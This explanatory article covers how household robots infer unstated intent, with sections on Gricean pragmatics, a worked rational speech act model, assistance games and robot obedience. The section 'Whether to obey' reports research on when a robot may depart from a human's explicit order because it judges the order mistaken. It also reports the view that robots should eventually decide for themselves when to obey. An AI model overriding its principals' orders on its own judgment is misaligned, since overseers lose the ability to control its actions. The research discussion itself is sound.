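# How instructed robots infer unstated intent and household preferences

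## What an instruction leaves unsaid

People who instruct household robots in ordinary language rarely say everything they want. Most requests are underspecified instructions, meaning commands that several different courses of action would satisfy, so the robot or its designers must choose among them. Research on how to choose draws on robotics, machine learning, and decades-older work in the philosophy of language.

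A robot's owner says "Clean the table" and walks out of the dining room. The table has two dirty mugs, a newspaper and a signed form on it. The instruction doesn't specify where the mugs go, whether the newspaper is rubbish or what to do with the form. Somebody who lived in the house would probably know without asking.

People leave more out of their instructions as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people video demonstrations of 15 tasks and collected the 750 instructions they would have given to another person. The researchers split each task into single manipulations, each with three components: an action, an object and a destination. Coverage is the share of a task's components that an instruction mentions. Carrying two mugs to the sink and a newspaper to a rack has nine components, and "Put the mugs and the newspaper away" covers six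 because it gives no destinations. Average coverage fell from 0.95 for one-step tasks to 0.74 for tasks of three or more steps, while the average instruction grew only from 9.1 words to 15.8. The share of components that could be identified from the words alone, without seeing the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27. The participants were writing to an imagined human, and the video had already determined the correct outcome, whereas nothing has done so for the robot at the dining table.

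### Five things a command can omit

The goal is the outcome the speaker wants. "Clean the table" might mean wiping the surface or clearing it so that somebody can work there, and a robot that wipes around the mugs does the first without the second. Some requests don't name a task. In *TaskGround* (2026), a study of household planning, a user remarks that a storm is getting worse and rain is coming into the office, and the agent has to infer the task from the state of the house.

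A command can also leave its referent unclear. The referent is the object a speaker means by a word or gesture. If the kitchen has a table too, "the table" could mean either one. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of faulty robot instructions, separates ambiguous referents ("pick up the red bowl" in a scene with two red bowls) from missing ones, where nothing in the scene fits the description.

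An instruction may also leave out constraints, which are limits on how the robot may do the job, such as keeping the paper dry or using no bleach on the wood. A missing constraint is especially easy to overlook because the robot can carry on without it. At the dining table, it may finish promptly but leave a wet form for the owner to discover. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents in general, not household robots, on tasks with one kind of information blurred or removed. Without a clear goal, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to ask. Without a clear constraint, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73.0 points.

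A household preference is how a particular person or home wants things done or placed, such as whether mugs go in the dishwasher or are washed by hand. Xu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Inferring the Unspoken* that people seldom state these preferences and mostly just act on them, so the evidence is in their past behavior. Current models tend to fall back on what people in general do. It is also hard to tell what silence about a preference means. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, distinguishes a speaker who does not care which option the listener picks from one who does care and trusts the listener to choose well, though both would say "Clean the table."

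The last omission is the social norm, a shared expectation about what is permitted or required, upheld by other people's reactions. For example, throwing away somebody else's signed form breaks a norm. Unlike a preference, which belongs to one household, a norm holds across many, although the five kinds of omission overlap. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) had people choose which object a request meant when a norm could decide it. Under the norm of serving with clean kitchen items, 58.6% of answers picked only the object that the norm favored, and another 33.1% picked it along with others. So if the owner asks for a mug and the only mugs in sight are dirty, the norm implies that the owner means one from the cupboard.

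### Literalism and over-inference

Literal interpretation is following the words of a command without using context. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker meant from the words, the situation and what else the speaker could have said.

Literalism means satisfying the words of an instruction while missing an obvious intention. A robot told to clean the table makes this mistake if it sweeps the mugs, newspaper and form into the bin and then wipes the bare wood. (In linguistics, as Ruytenbeek explains in *Indirect Speech Acts*, literalism is the thesis that a sentence's grammatical type predicts what act the speaker performs with it.) Over-inference means acting on a guessed intention that the person did not have. A robot makes this mistake if it recycles the newspaper because it carries yesterday's date, when the owner was halfway through the crossword. The same robot can make both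 mistakes while cleaning one table, if it soaks the form as it wipes and also throws out the crossword.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday social situations for robots, penalizes both missing an implied intention and inventing one. In one case, the robot has left a box in a walkway and a person says, "Wow, you've really made plenty of room." The robot should move the box, and it fails if it replies to the literal meaning. In the tests of whether a robot keeps track of what each person knows, it also fails if it attributes to someone an intention they don't have.

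Correcting one failure can make the other more likely. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to make no biased assumptions about the user's intent or preferences when an instruction is underspecified. This is a reasonable guard against over-inference, and it would save the crossword. But a robot that applied it without exception would also stop assuming that a signed form is worth keeping. Telling the robot to look harder for unstated wishes would save the form, but it would also make the robot more likely to decide that the form is ready to post.

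*NormAct* (2026) provides some evidence that attending to an unstated norm can hurt performance on the stated task. It gave three planners ordinary household goals with an unstated norm attached. With no hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. A specific hint helped overall, raising norm compliance to 63.8% and cutting failures from 79.7% to 49.4%. But failures in which the planner could not satisfy the norm and the goal together rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These were not cases of over-inference, since the norm did apply.

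### How speakers mean more than they say

The standard account of why listeners can work out what a speaker leaves unsaid comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argues that talk is normally a joint effort, and that speakers follow a cooperative principle by contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under the principle's four groups of maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

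Grice saw talking as a kind of purposive behavior and gave each group of his conversational maxims a counterpart in physical help, which makes the scheme unusually easy to apply to robots. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects to be handed four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and while mixing a cake does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth that will be useful later. A helper should also make clear what he is doing and do it promptly.

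A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, by relying on the listener to assume that the speaker is cooperating. Suppose the robot asks, "Shall I clear the table?" and the owner answers, "There's a signed form on it." The owner hasn't said yes or no. But nothing suggests that the owner has stopped cooperating, and the answer is relevant only if the owner thinks the form matters to the clearing. Since the owner can expect the listener to recognize this, the owner has implied that the form needs care. The owner can cancel the implication by adding, "but it's only the spare copy, so bin it."

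Grice noted that several explanations may restore the assumption of cooperation, and that an implicature can then be an open-ended set of alternatives. The owner might mean "leave the table alone", "clear everything except the form" or "put the form somewhere safe first." A person in conversation can leave the meaning unsettled for a while, but a robot has to choose an action. The rational speech act model, a probabilistic model in which a listener reasons about a speaker who chooses words to be informative, handles this by giving each candidate meaning a weight.

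The other problem is that Grice's reasoning requires background knowledge that both parties have and assume the other has. An owner who gives the original command without mentioning the form may think it needs no special treatment, or may think any sensible helper would keep it safe, so there is no need to mention it. The right reading depends on what the owner believes the robot knows, and owners of new machines can easily be wrong about that. Grice also framed the maxims around exchanging information, and said himself that the scheme needed widening to cover directing other people's actions.

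Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, observes that in the simplest cases a speaker means exactly what the sentence says, while in others the speaker also means something more. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes, but it is mainly a request. An indirect request is a request phrased as something else, such as a question or a remark. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, lays out the structure that Searle and others gave to indirect requests. The literal act comes first logically, and the speaker makes the request by means of it. To infer the request from the literal act, the listener needs shared facts about the situation, the assumption that the speaker is being relevant, and a convention of the language, such as the English one of asking whether someone can do something in order to request that they do it.

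When the owner asks, "Can you take the mugs to the kitchen?", they are literally asking what the robot can do. Both know there are dirty mugs on the table, and an answer alone would leave them there. The question makes sense if the owner wants the mugs moved, and English speakers routinely make requests this way. A robot that replied "Yes, I can" and stayed put would have answered the question but ignored the request. Clark, who later telephoned 950 merchants to test how people answer such questions, counts a reply of that kind as either a misunderstanding or a deliberate refusal to cooperate. But a new owner may really want to know whether the robot can carry mugs, a complication that hardly arises between adults at a dinner table.

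Remarks are harder to interpret than questions about ability. "It's cold in here", one of Ruytenbeek's examples, can serve as a request to close the window, but it mentions neither a window nor an action, and turning up the heating would also address the complaint. This problem did not arise for the conversational robots of the 1990s because they accepted only a small, fixed set of commands, as Mavridis recounts in *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014).

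Searle gave a reason to doubt that users can say exactly what they want. Even a completely literal order rests on background assumptions. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, quotes Searle's case of a man who is told to cut the grass and rushes out and stabs it with a knife. The man has not obeyed, although "cut" is neither ambiguous nor figurative. There are indefinitely many such assumptions, and any sentence that spells one out brings in others. "Keep the form dry", for example, assumes that the robot will not leave the form on a hot stove. A robot that "just follows the words" therefore still relies on assumptions that its designers or its training data supplied. Detailed instructions can also say too much. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, argue that users who program a robot step by step can end up specifying more than they mean, including an order of steps that they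 never cared about.

### Where an interpretation can sit in a robot

Those assumptions enter at different points in the two common designs. In one, the planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Given the instruction and a view of the room, it outputs a sequence of skills, such as picking up a mug or opening a cupboard, which separate controllers carry out. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a similar planner that uses a language model. The planner checks whether each action phrase matches exactly one skill and whether the location is complete. If either check fails, the robot offers the user a choice instead of guessing. This catches "put the mugs away." But "put everything from the table in the kitchen bin" could pass both checks even with the signed form on the table, because they cover only what the robot can execute, not what the owner would want.

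This design allows an explicit interpretation between the instruction and the plan. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robotics thesis, calls that stage the intent interface and separates it from planning so that people can examine the interpretation on its own. Xu and colleagues have a model write down the preference it inferred, such as washing fruit before eating it, and then plan from that sentence. An owner who saw "the newspaper is rubbish" on a screen could correct it before the robot moved.

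The other design is the vision-language-action policy, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Interpretation is either implicit in what the policy learned or done beforehand by another model, which turns the owner's words into explicit commands. Policies seem to learn little about interpreting instructions on their own, and robot training data consists largely of short, repetitive commands. Xu and Wu ran three policies on 120 simulated tasks, varying only the wording. The strongest, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Its success rate was 33.5% when the instruction described the desired outcome instead, and 22.8% when it stated only an intention ("I want the objects sorted by color"). Vague language apparently didn't cause most of the failures, since the policy failed on 62% of the fully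 explicit instructions.

A translator upstream would also have to split the job into separate commands. For another of the policies, π0-FAST, giving the same explicit commands one at a time raised success from 8.2% to 19.5%. A translator can still infer too much. If it turns "Clean the table" into "put the newspaper in the bin", the policy receives a clear order with no indication that it was based on a guess.

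### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied this in several ways, which answer different questions. Probabilistic models and simulated households can establish what a listener should conclude if speakers behave as the model assumes. Laboratory studies test whether people do behave that way by recording how they phrase requests, point at things and react when a robot misreads them. Records of where people put their belongings show how much homes differ and how much of a home's arrangement a system can predict from a few examples. Benchmarks measure whether a model chooses the response that their designers or annotators marked as right, and policy tests measure whether the robot's movements then match the instruction. Physical trials can show whether the whole system works on real objects, and trials in homes can show whether the people who live there wanted what the robot did.

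## A probabilistic model of what the speaker meant

Grice did not specify which of several possible meanings a listener should choose. Frank and Goodman (2012) expressed part of his reasoning as a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. They set out the general version, the rational speech act model, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016).

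In the model, a listener imagines a speaker who chooses words with a simpler listener in mind. Each of the three has a formula below, where *m* is a meaning, here an outcome that the robot's owner might want, and *u* is an utterance. The prior, P(*m*), is the probability that the robot gives to each meaning before it hears the instruction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each probability is found by calculating the right-hand side for every option and dividing by the total, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

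The simplest agent is the literal listener, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them:

L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ fits(*u*, *m*) × P(*m*)

Here fits(*u*, *m*) is 1 if the utterance *u* is true of the meaning *m* and 0 if it isn't. The literal listener gives zero probability to the meanings that the words exclude and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

The speaker has a meaning to get across and picks words by their likely effect on the literal listener:

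S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(*m* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

An utterance scores higher the more likely it is to lead the literal listener to the intended meaning, and lower the greater its cost, C(*u*). This cost is the effort of saying the utterance, which is greater for longer sentences and rarer words. The rationality parameter, α, controls how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the highest score. When α is near 0, the speaker chooses almost at random among the utterances that fit, and when it is high, the speaker almost always picks the top-scoring one. If every utterance has the same cost, the formula reduces to the literal listener's probability raised to the power α.

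The pragmatic listener, which is the part the robot plays, reasons backwards from the words to the speaker:

L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

By Bayes' rule, a meaning is more probable if it was likely to begin with and if a speaker who meant it would have been likely to use these words.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) match the parts of the speaker's formula to three of Grice's four groups of maxims: truth to quality, informativeness to quantity, and cost to manner. The basic version leaves out the fourth, relevance, but Goodman and Frank describe an extension that adds it by rewarding the speaker only for information about the current topic.

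### Working through "clear the dishes"

Suppose the table holds some dishes and a newspaper, and the owner says "Clear the dishes." The robot considers two meanings, dishes only and everything. It assumes that the owner's only other option was to say "Clear everything," and that both commands take the same effort to say. Clearing the whole table also clears the dishes, so "clear the dishes" fits both meanings, while "clear everything" fits only the second.

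With equal priors, a literal listener who hears "clear the dishes" assigns probability 1/2 to each meaning, dishes only or everything. One who hears "clear everything" is certain the speaker wants everything cleared. A speaker who wants only the dishes cleared always says "clear the dishes", because the other phrase would be false. A speaker who wants everything cleared can use either phrase, and at rationality 1 chooses between them in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to understand each correctly. Those likelihoods are 1/2 and 1, so this speaker says "clear the dishes" with probability 1/3 and "clear everything" with probability 2/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "clear the dishes" therefore compares 1 × 1/2 for dishes only with 1/3 × 1/2 for everything, and gives dishes only a probability of 3/4. This is higher than the literal listener's 1/2 because an owner who wanted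 everything cleared would have been more likely to say "clear everything".

A more rational speaker makes the inference stronger. At rationality 4, a speaker who wants everything cleared gives "clear the dishes" a weight of 1/16 and "clear everything" a weight of 1, and so says "clear the dishes" only 1 time in 17. The probability that the speaker wants only the dishes cleared then rises to 17/18. A higher utterance cost for "clear everything" weakens the inference. If that cost were 0.69 more than the cost of "clear the dishes", a speaker at rationality 1 who wanted everything cleared would use the two phrases equally often, and the probability of wanting only the dishes cleared would be 2/3.

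Now suppose that the prior probability of the owner wanting everything cleared is 0.9, perhaps because this owner has nearly always wanted a bare table by bedtime, and that the literal listener uses the same prior. A literal listener who hears "clear the dishes" is then 90% sure that everything should go. A speaker who wants everything cleared therefore loses little by using the vaguer phrase, and at rationality 1 uses it with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The pragmatic listener compares 1 × 0.1 for dishes only with 0.47 × 0.9 for everything, which gives dishes only a probability of about 0.19, so the robot takes the newspaper too.

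The prior can therefore outweigh the words. The instruction nearly doubled the probability of "dishes only" from 0.1, but that meaning remained the less likely one. As Scontras and colleagues point out, a listener in this model can draw the pragmatic inference and still believe the meaning it counts against. Whether that is good judgment or over-inference depends on where the 0.9 came from. Thirty evenings in this house would be a fair basis for it, but a guess about what people in general want would not, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases.

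The result also depends on whether the literal listener uses the prior, as in Goodman and Frank's formula, or weighs all the fitting meanings equally, as in Frank and Goodman's. The table gives the probability of "dishes only" under each version.

| Prior on "everything" | Rationality 1 | Rationality 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.9, shared by the literal listener | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.9, ignored by the literal listener | 0.25 | 0.65 |

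At rationality 4, this choice determines what happens to the newspaper. If the owner expects the robot to start with no idea, not saying "everything" is strong evidence that the owner didn't mean it, but the evidence is weak if the owner can count on the robot to guess "everything" anyway. Few owners of a new robot could say which they expect.

### Whether people reason this way

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Each person saw one set of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Some bet on which word a speaker would use for one of the objects, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue." A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, which gave the researchers a measured prior. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at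 0.99. Without the easy cases, where the model predicted bets of 0 or 100, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, noticed that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17% of the original trials. They ran three new experiments and compared the model with a literal listener that used the measured prior. The full model did no better overall, and participants showed signs of pragmatic reasoning in 2 of 24 conditions. In one experiment, participants had to help disarm a bomb, which they found more engaging. When participants saw a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 61% of those told "blue" chose the blue boot, as the model predicts. Only 37% of those told "boot" chose it, although a speaker who meant the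 green boot could have said "green." However, each participant got one trial with an imaginary partner, which gives people little reason to think hard about the speaker. The measured prior may also already include some reasoning about speakers.

Another experiment found that the basic model gives the prior too much weight. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, asked people how many of 15 marbles would sink if thrown into a pool, along with dozens of similar questions. Other participants then read a witness's report, such as "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles nearly always sink, so in the basic model the prior overrides the usual inference from "some" to "not all." Participants drew the inference anyway, apparently because they concluded that something was odd about these marbles.

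Degen and colleagues captured this by letting the listener doubt its own prior. If the usual expectations may not apply, the listener also considers a case in which all outcomes are equally likely. This change reduced the mean squared error in the predicted number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15. In the dining table example, if the robot starts with even odds that its 0.9 prior doesn't apply tonight, the probability of "dishes only" rises from 0.19 to 0.50 at rationality 1. That seems closer to how a person would interpret the request, since an owner who always wants the table bare but tonight mentions only the dishes may well mean that tonight is different. A probability of 0.50 also gives the robot a good reason to ask.

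### Following directions with many steps

The dishes example has two meanings and two utterances, all listed in advance. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) applied the same idea to directions with several steps, which have too many possible meanings and wordings to list. They trained listener neural networks to turn directions into actions and speaker networks to turn actions into directions, both on examples from people. When the system receives a direction, the listener networks propose up to 40 sequences of actions, and the speaker networks estimate how likely a person would have been to describe each sequence in the words given. The system picks the sequence with the best combined listener and speaker score.

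One instruction for navigating a virtual building was "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects." The ordinary listener passed two objects but walked too far, stopping by a sofa. The pragmatic listener stopped earlier, because somebody who wanted it to reach the sofa would probably have said "go to the sofa."

In the virtual building, pragmatic inference raised accuracy on single sentences by 3.24 or 4.76 percentage points, depending on how the researchers set the starting orientation. On whole routes, accuracy rose from 24.79% to 34.05% in one setup and from 13.53% to 24.50% in the other, gains of 9.26 and 10.97 points. In three other tasks, the gains were 2.3 points for mixing beakers, 1.8 for moving figures around a scene and 0.0 for arranging shapes. Extra computing power doesn't explain the improvement, because ten listener networks and ten speaker networks together beat twenty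 listeners in all four comparisons, though by only half a point in the shapes task.

Pragmatic inference helped more when the system was giving the directions. People who followed its pragmatic directions reached the right end state 12.4 to 46.0 points more often than people who followed its ordinary ones. This makes sense because the people who gave directions in these datasets were already trying to be clear, which left a listener less to correct. They were also describing one correct end state, like the participants in Xu and Wu's study, whereas "Clear the table" may not describe the wanted outcome at all.

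### Instructions and descriptions

The speaker in the basic model wants to be understood, but a robot's owner mostly wants things to turn out well. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, gave the speaker this second aim. In their experiment, participants played guides helping tourists pick valuable mushrooms. A mushroom's value was the sum of the values of its color and texture, which only the guide knew. The guide could send one message, either an instruction naming a mushroom to take or a description giving the value of one feature, such as "spotted is +1."

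The guide could see the first patch of mushrooms, but some tourists would go on to other patches alone. The total number of patches is the horizon, H, and the model's speaker chooses a message by its usefulness over the whole trip:

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

When a tourist will visit only one patch, only the mushrooms in view matter, so it is hard to do better than naming the best one. The longer the tourist will be alone, the more it helps to know what makes a mushroom valuable. The participants mostly favored instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for the rest.

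After exclusions, 99 participants had sent 2,772 messages. The researchers gave each message to several simulated listeners and calculated what each listener would earn on average across all possible patches, where perfect choices earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79. The best pragmatic listener, which inferred the guide's horizon and the feature values together, earned 0.94. Pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 with a horizon of one patch and 0.91 with a horizon of four. A listener given the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the best listener, because real guides didn't follow the theory exactly.

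But pragmatic reading helped only on the 1,203 instructions, where it raised the average reward by about 0.42. It lowered the average reward by about 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions.

A literal listener learns very little from an instruction. If the guide says to take the spotted green mushroom and the next patch has none, the literal listener picks at random. The pragmatic listener infers what values would have led a helpful guide to choose that mushroom, concludes that spots or greenness are probably good, and uses this in every later patch. The literal listener can also be too obedient. In a further simulation, where the listeners continued to learn from experience, it kept taking the mushroom the guide had named even after it had evidence that another kind was worth more. This mattered because in 57% of the instructions the guide named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall.

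Pragmatic inference adds less to a description, which already contains the general knowledge that the listener would otherwise have to infer. It could also introduce errors, because the model wrongly assumed that guides cared only about the tourist's reward. Such a speaker has no reason to be accurate, and might say "spotted is +2" when the truth is +1 to make sure the tourist picks a spotted one. The guides had almost always told the truth, so the pragmatic listener was over-inferring mildly when it gave substantial probability to values other than the stated one. Sumers and colleagues suggest giving the model's speaker a preference for truth as well as for reward.

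The result suggests that a household robot should look for the reason behind an instruction, such as "Put this pan on the top shelf," but simply believe a description, such as "That pan scratches easily." However, the result comes from people choosing single messages from menus, whereas owners can give an instruction and its reason together.

### Objections to the model

Someone has to supply the list of things the speaker could have said, and the robot's inference can depend heavily on that list. Adding "Clear only the dishes" to the dishes example, at the same cost as the other two phrases, means that an owner who wants only the dishes cleared also has a more precise option. With equal priors and rationality 1, that owner would say "clear the dishes" 1/3 of the time, and so would an owner who wants everything cleared. The robot therefore still assigns probability 1/2 to each meaning after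 hearing the phrase, and learns nothing from the owner's choice of words.

Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no settled method for choosing the alternatives. Penalizing longer phrases partly addresses the problem, since people don't usually bother to say "only." A one-unit penalty brings the probability of the dishes-only reading back up to 0.63. Goodman and Frank suggest restricting the list with rules of grammar. Fried and colleagues learned from human directions how people describe routes, which avoids writing the list by hand but ties the robot to the way those people talked.

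The model also assumes that the speaker is cooperative, well informed and good at choosing words. Household members may not be, especially when they are tired or very young. Goodman and Frank agree that real speakers can be egocentric and make mistakes. They present the model as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically. That is a fair defense of a theory of human listeners, but a robot that makes the same assumption can still misunderstand a speaker who doesn't fit it.

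A better reply is to make the speaker part of what the robot has to infer. Goodman and Frank do this by adding a variable *s* for the type of speaker:

L₁(*m*, *s* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*, *s*) × P(*s*) × P(*m*)

Speaker types can differ in what they know, what they are talking about or how they use words. An owner who calls "Clear the dishes" from the hall may have forgotten that the newspaper is there, in which case not mentioning it implies nothing. Two examples of this approach are the listener that inferred the guide's horizon and the one that doubted its prior. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, also lets the listener revise its estimate of how rational the speaker is. The robot must now infer both the speaker's type and the goal from one short command, so it also needs a reasonable prior over speaker types. A bad prior can do harm, as the mushroom descriptions showed,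 and the same risk arises whenever a robot infers someone's values from their behavior.

The model can also require a lot of computation. If a table has ten objects, and the robot can leave each one alone or take it to the sink, the shelf or the bin, there are 4¹⁰ possible outcomes, a little over a million. The speaker's formula has to score every utterance for every outcome, and each score depends on a literal listener who considers all the outcomes that fit the utterance. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that the calculation can become impractical as the number of outcomes or utterances grows.

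The practical answer is to shorten the list, as Fried and colleagues did by having one model propose candidates and another score them. Later systems use language models to judge how likely a person with a given goal would be to say the command. Scontras and colleagues add that the formulas describe the problem a listener has to solve, not necessarily how listeners solve it, so approximating the exhaustive calculation is legitimate. But the robot can only choose among the candidates on its shortlist. If every plan there moves the signed form, the robot can't choose to leave it on the table, however well it reasons about the owner.

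## When to depart from the literal command

The robot has to consider how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as how probable each meaning is. Recycling a signed form by mistake, for example, is worse than the small nuisance of leaving a newspaper on the table, because the form may be impossible to recover.

### A loose sheet on the table

Suppose the owner says "Clean the table" and the robot finds a loose sheet of paper among the mugs. Let *p* be the probability that the owner wants the sheet. The robot can discard it, leave it where it is, or set it aside in a tray. Discarding a wanted sheet costs 100, in some unit of annoyance, and leaving rubbish on the table costs 1. Setting the sheet aside costs 0.5 either way, because the owner has to look through the tray. The other outcomes cost nothing, so the expected costs are:

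- discard: 100 × *p*
- leave: 1 × (1 − *p*)
- set aside: 0.5

Discarding the sheet is best only if *p* is below 0.005, and leaving it is best only if *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.05, the sheet is 95% likely to be rubbish, but the robot should still set it aside, because the expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.95 for leaving it and 5 for discarding it.

Now suppose that *p* is really 0.05 but the robot believes it is 0.002. The robot calculates an expected cost of 0.2 for discarding the sheet and throws it out. The true expected cost is 5, ten times the cost of setting the sheet aside. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but an error of less than five percentage points in its estimate of *p* leads it to the wrong choice. The robot could also ask the owner, which at *p* = 0.05 would be the best option if the owner could answer reliably and the interruption cost less than 0.5.

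### Serving a goal that only the human knows

The calculation takes *p* as given, but a person who is present can change the robot's beliefs. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) treats exact knowledge of the goal as realistic only in industrial settings with repetitive tasks, so a household robot will usually be uncertain about the goal.

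The robot aims to maximize the human's reward, which is different from adopting the human's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, without wanting coffee for itself.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the researchers' examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

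Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each item is worth 1. If the robot sees two staples and assumes the human is maximizing only the value of those two items, it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains about 4 in the second. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

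The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot estimated these preferences more accurately, and later performed better, when the human's demonstrations were designed to teach it than when they only pursued the human's immediate reward. However, the best joint strategy assumes that the human and the robot have agreed in advance how to act and interpret each other, which the researchers call infeasible in practice. Finding that strategy also takes a lot of computation, although *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor.

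### Whether to obey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a version in which the human orders one action each round, and the robot either takes it or does something else. The human knows what they want and is more likely to give better orders, but sometimes gives a poor one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot must learn the weights from the orders. In most of the analysis, nothing that happens in one round affects the next.

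If the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the weights has an expected reward at least as high as obeying in every round, because obeying is always one of its options. It departs from an order only when it expects to do better. The best robot obeys every order only if the human never gives a poor one. If an owner has ordered a cool wash for wool thirty times and orders a hot one tonight, the robot may reasonably suspect a slip. In the long run, the robot can improve more on simple obedience for people who make more mistakes, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence.

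This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In the simulations, where the human usually cared about ten features, robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models added irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

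Suppose the robot clearing the dining table evaluates plans only by how many objects it removes, and the owner says, "Clear the mugs but leave the form." If removing objects is good, removing everything is better than following the order, and if it is bad, removing nothing is better. No preference about the number of objects can make the owner's order the single best plan, so the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake. A robot that also considered whether a document was important could have understood it.

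Milli and colleagues found that a simpler way of learning offers a partial safeguard. The robot uses a maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the human's orders most probable, without a prior. If the size of the weights is limited, the robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights could make that order best. Misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change this robot's actions, but it can change those of the theoretically best robot.

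The robot can check its own model by obeying for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it estimates the weight the human gives each feature from that order alone, then checks whether those weights would lead it to do what the human asked. If they often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. Robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

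The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They suggest that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

This advice is hard to apply to a household robot because each order in the model names exactly one action. "Leave the form alone" comes close to that, and the case for obeying it is strong. "Clean the table" doesn't specify what to do with the loose sheet, so the robot has to interpret the command before it can obey. The model also treats rounds as independent, which leaves out much of what makes disobedience dangerous, since a form shredded in one round would be missing from every later one.

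### Whether to assume that people are teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what a robot should assume about the person it is learning from. A literal human just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human acts to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the first kind of human, and a pedagogic robot assumes the second. Both robots infer a goal, so "literal" here does not mean that the robot follows commands word for word. The pedagogic robot resembles the pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model.

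The paper's example is a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to 0, which is a mistake if the grass is allowed and the person was only walking to the door.

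Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings rank as follows in any game where the human and robot share a payoff, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic human. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is never better than the reverse mistake. A pedagogic robot could still do better on average if most people taught as the model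 expects.

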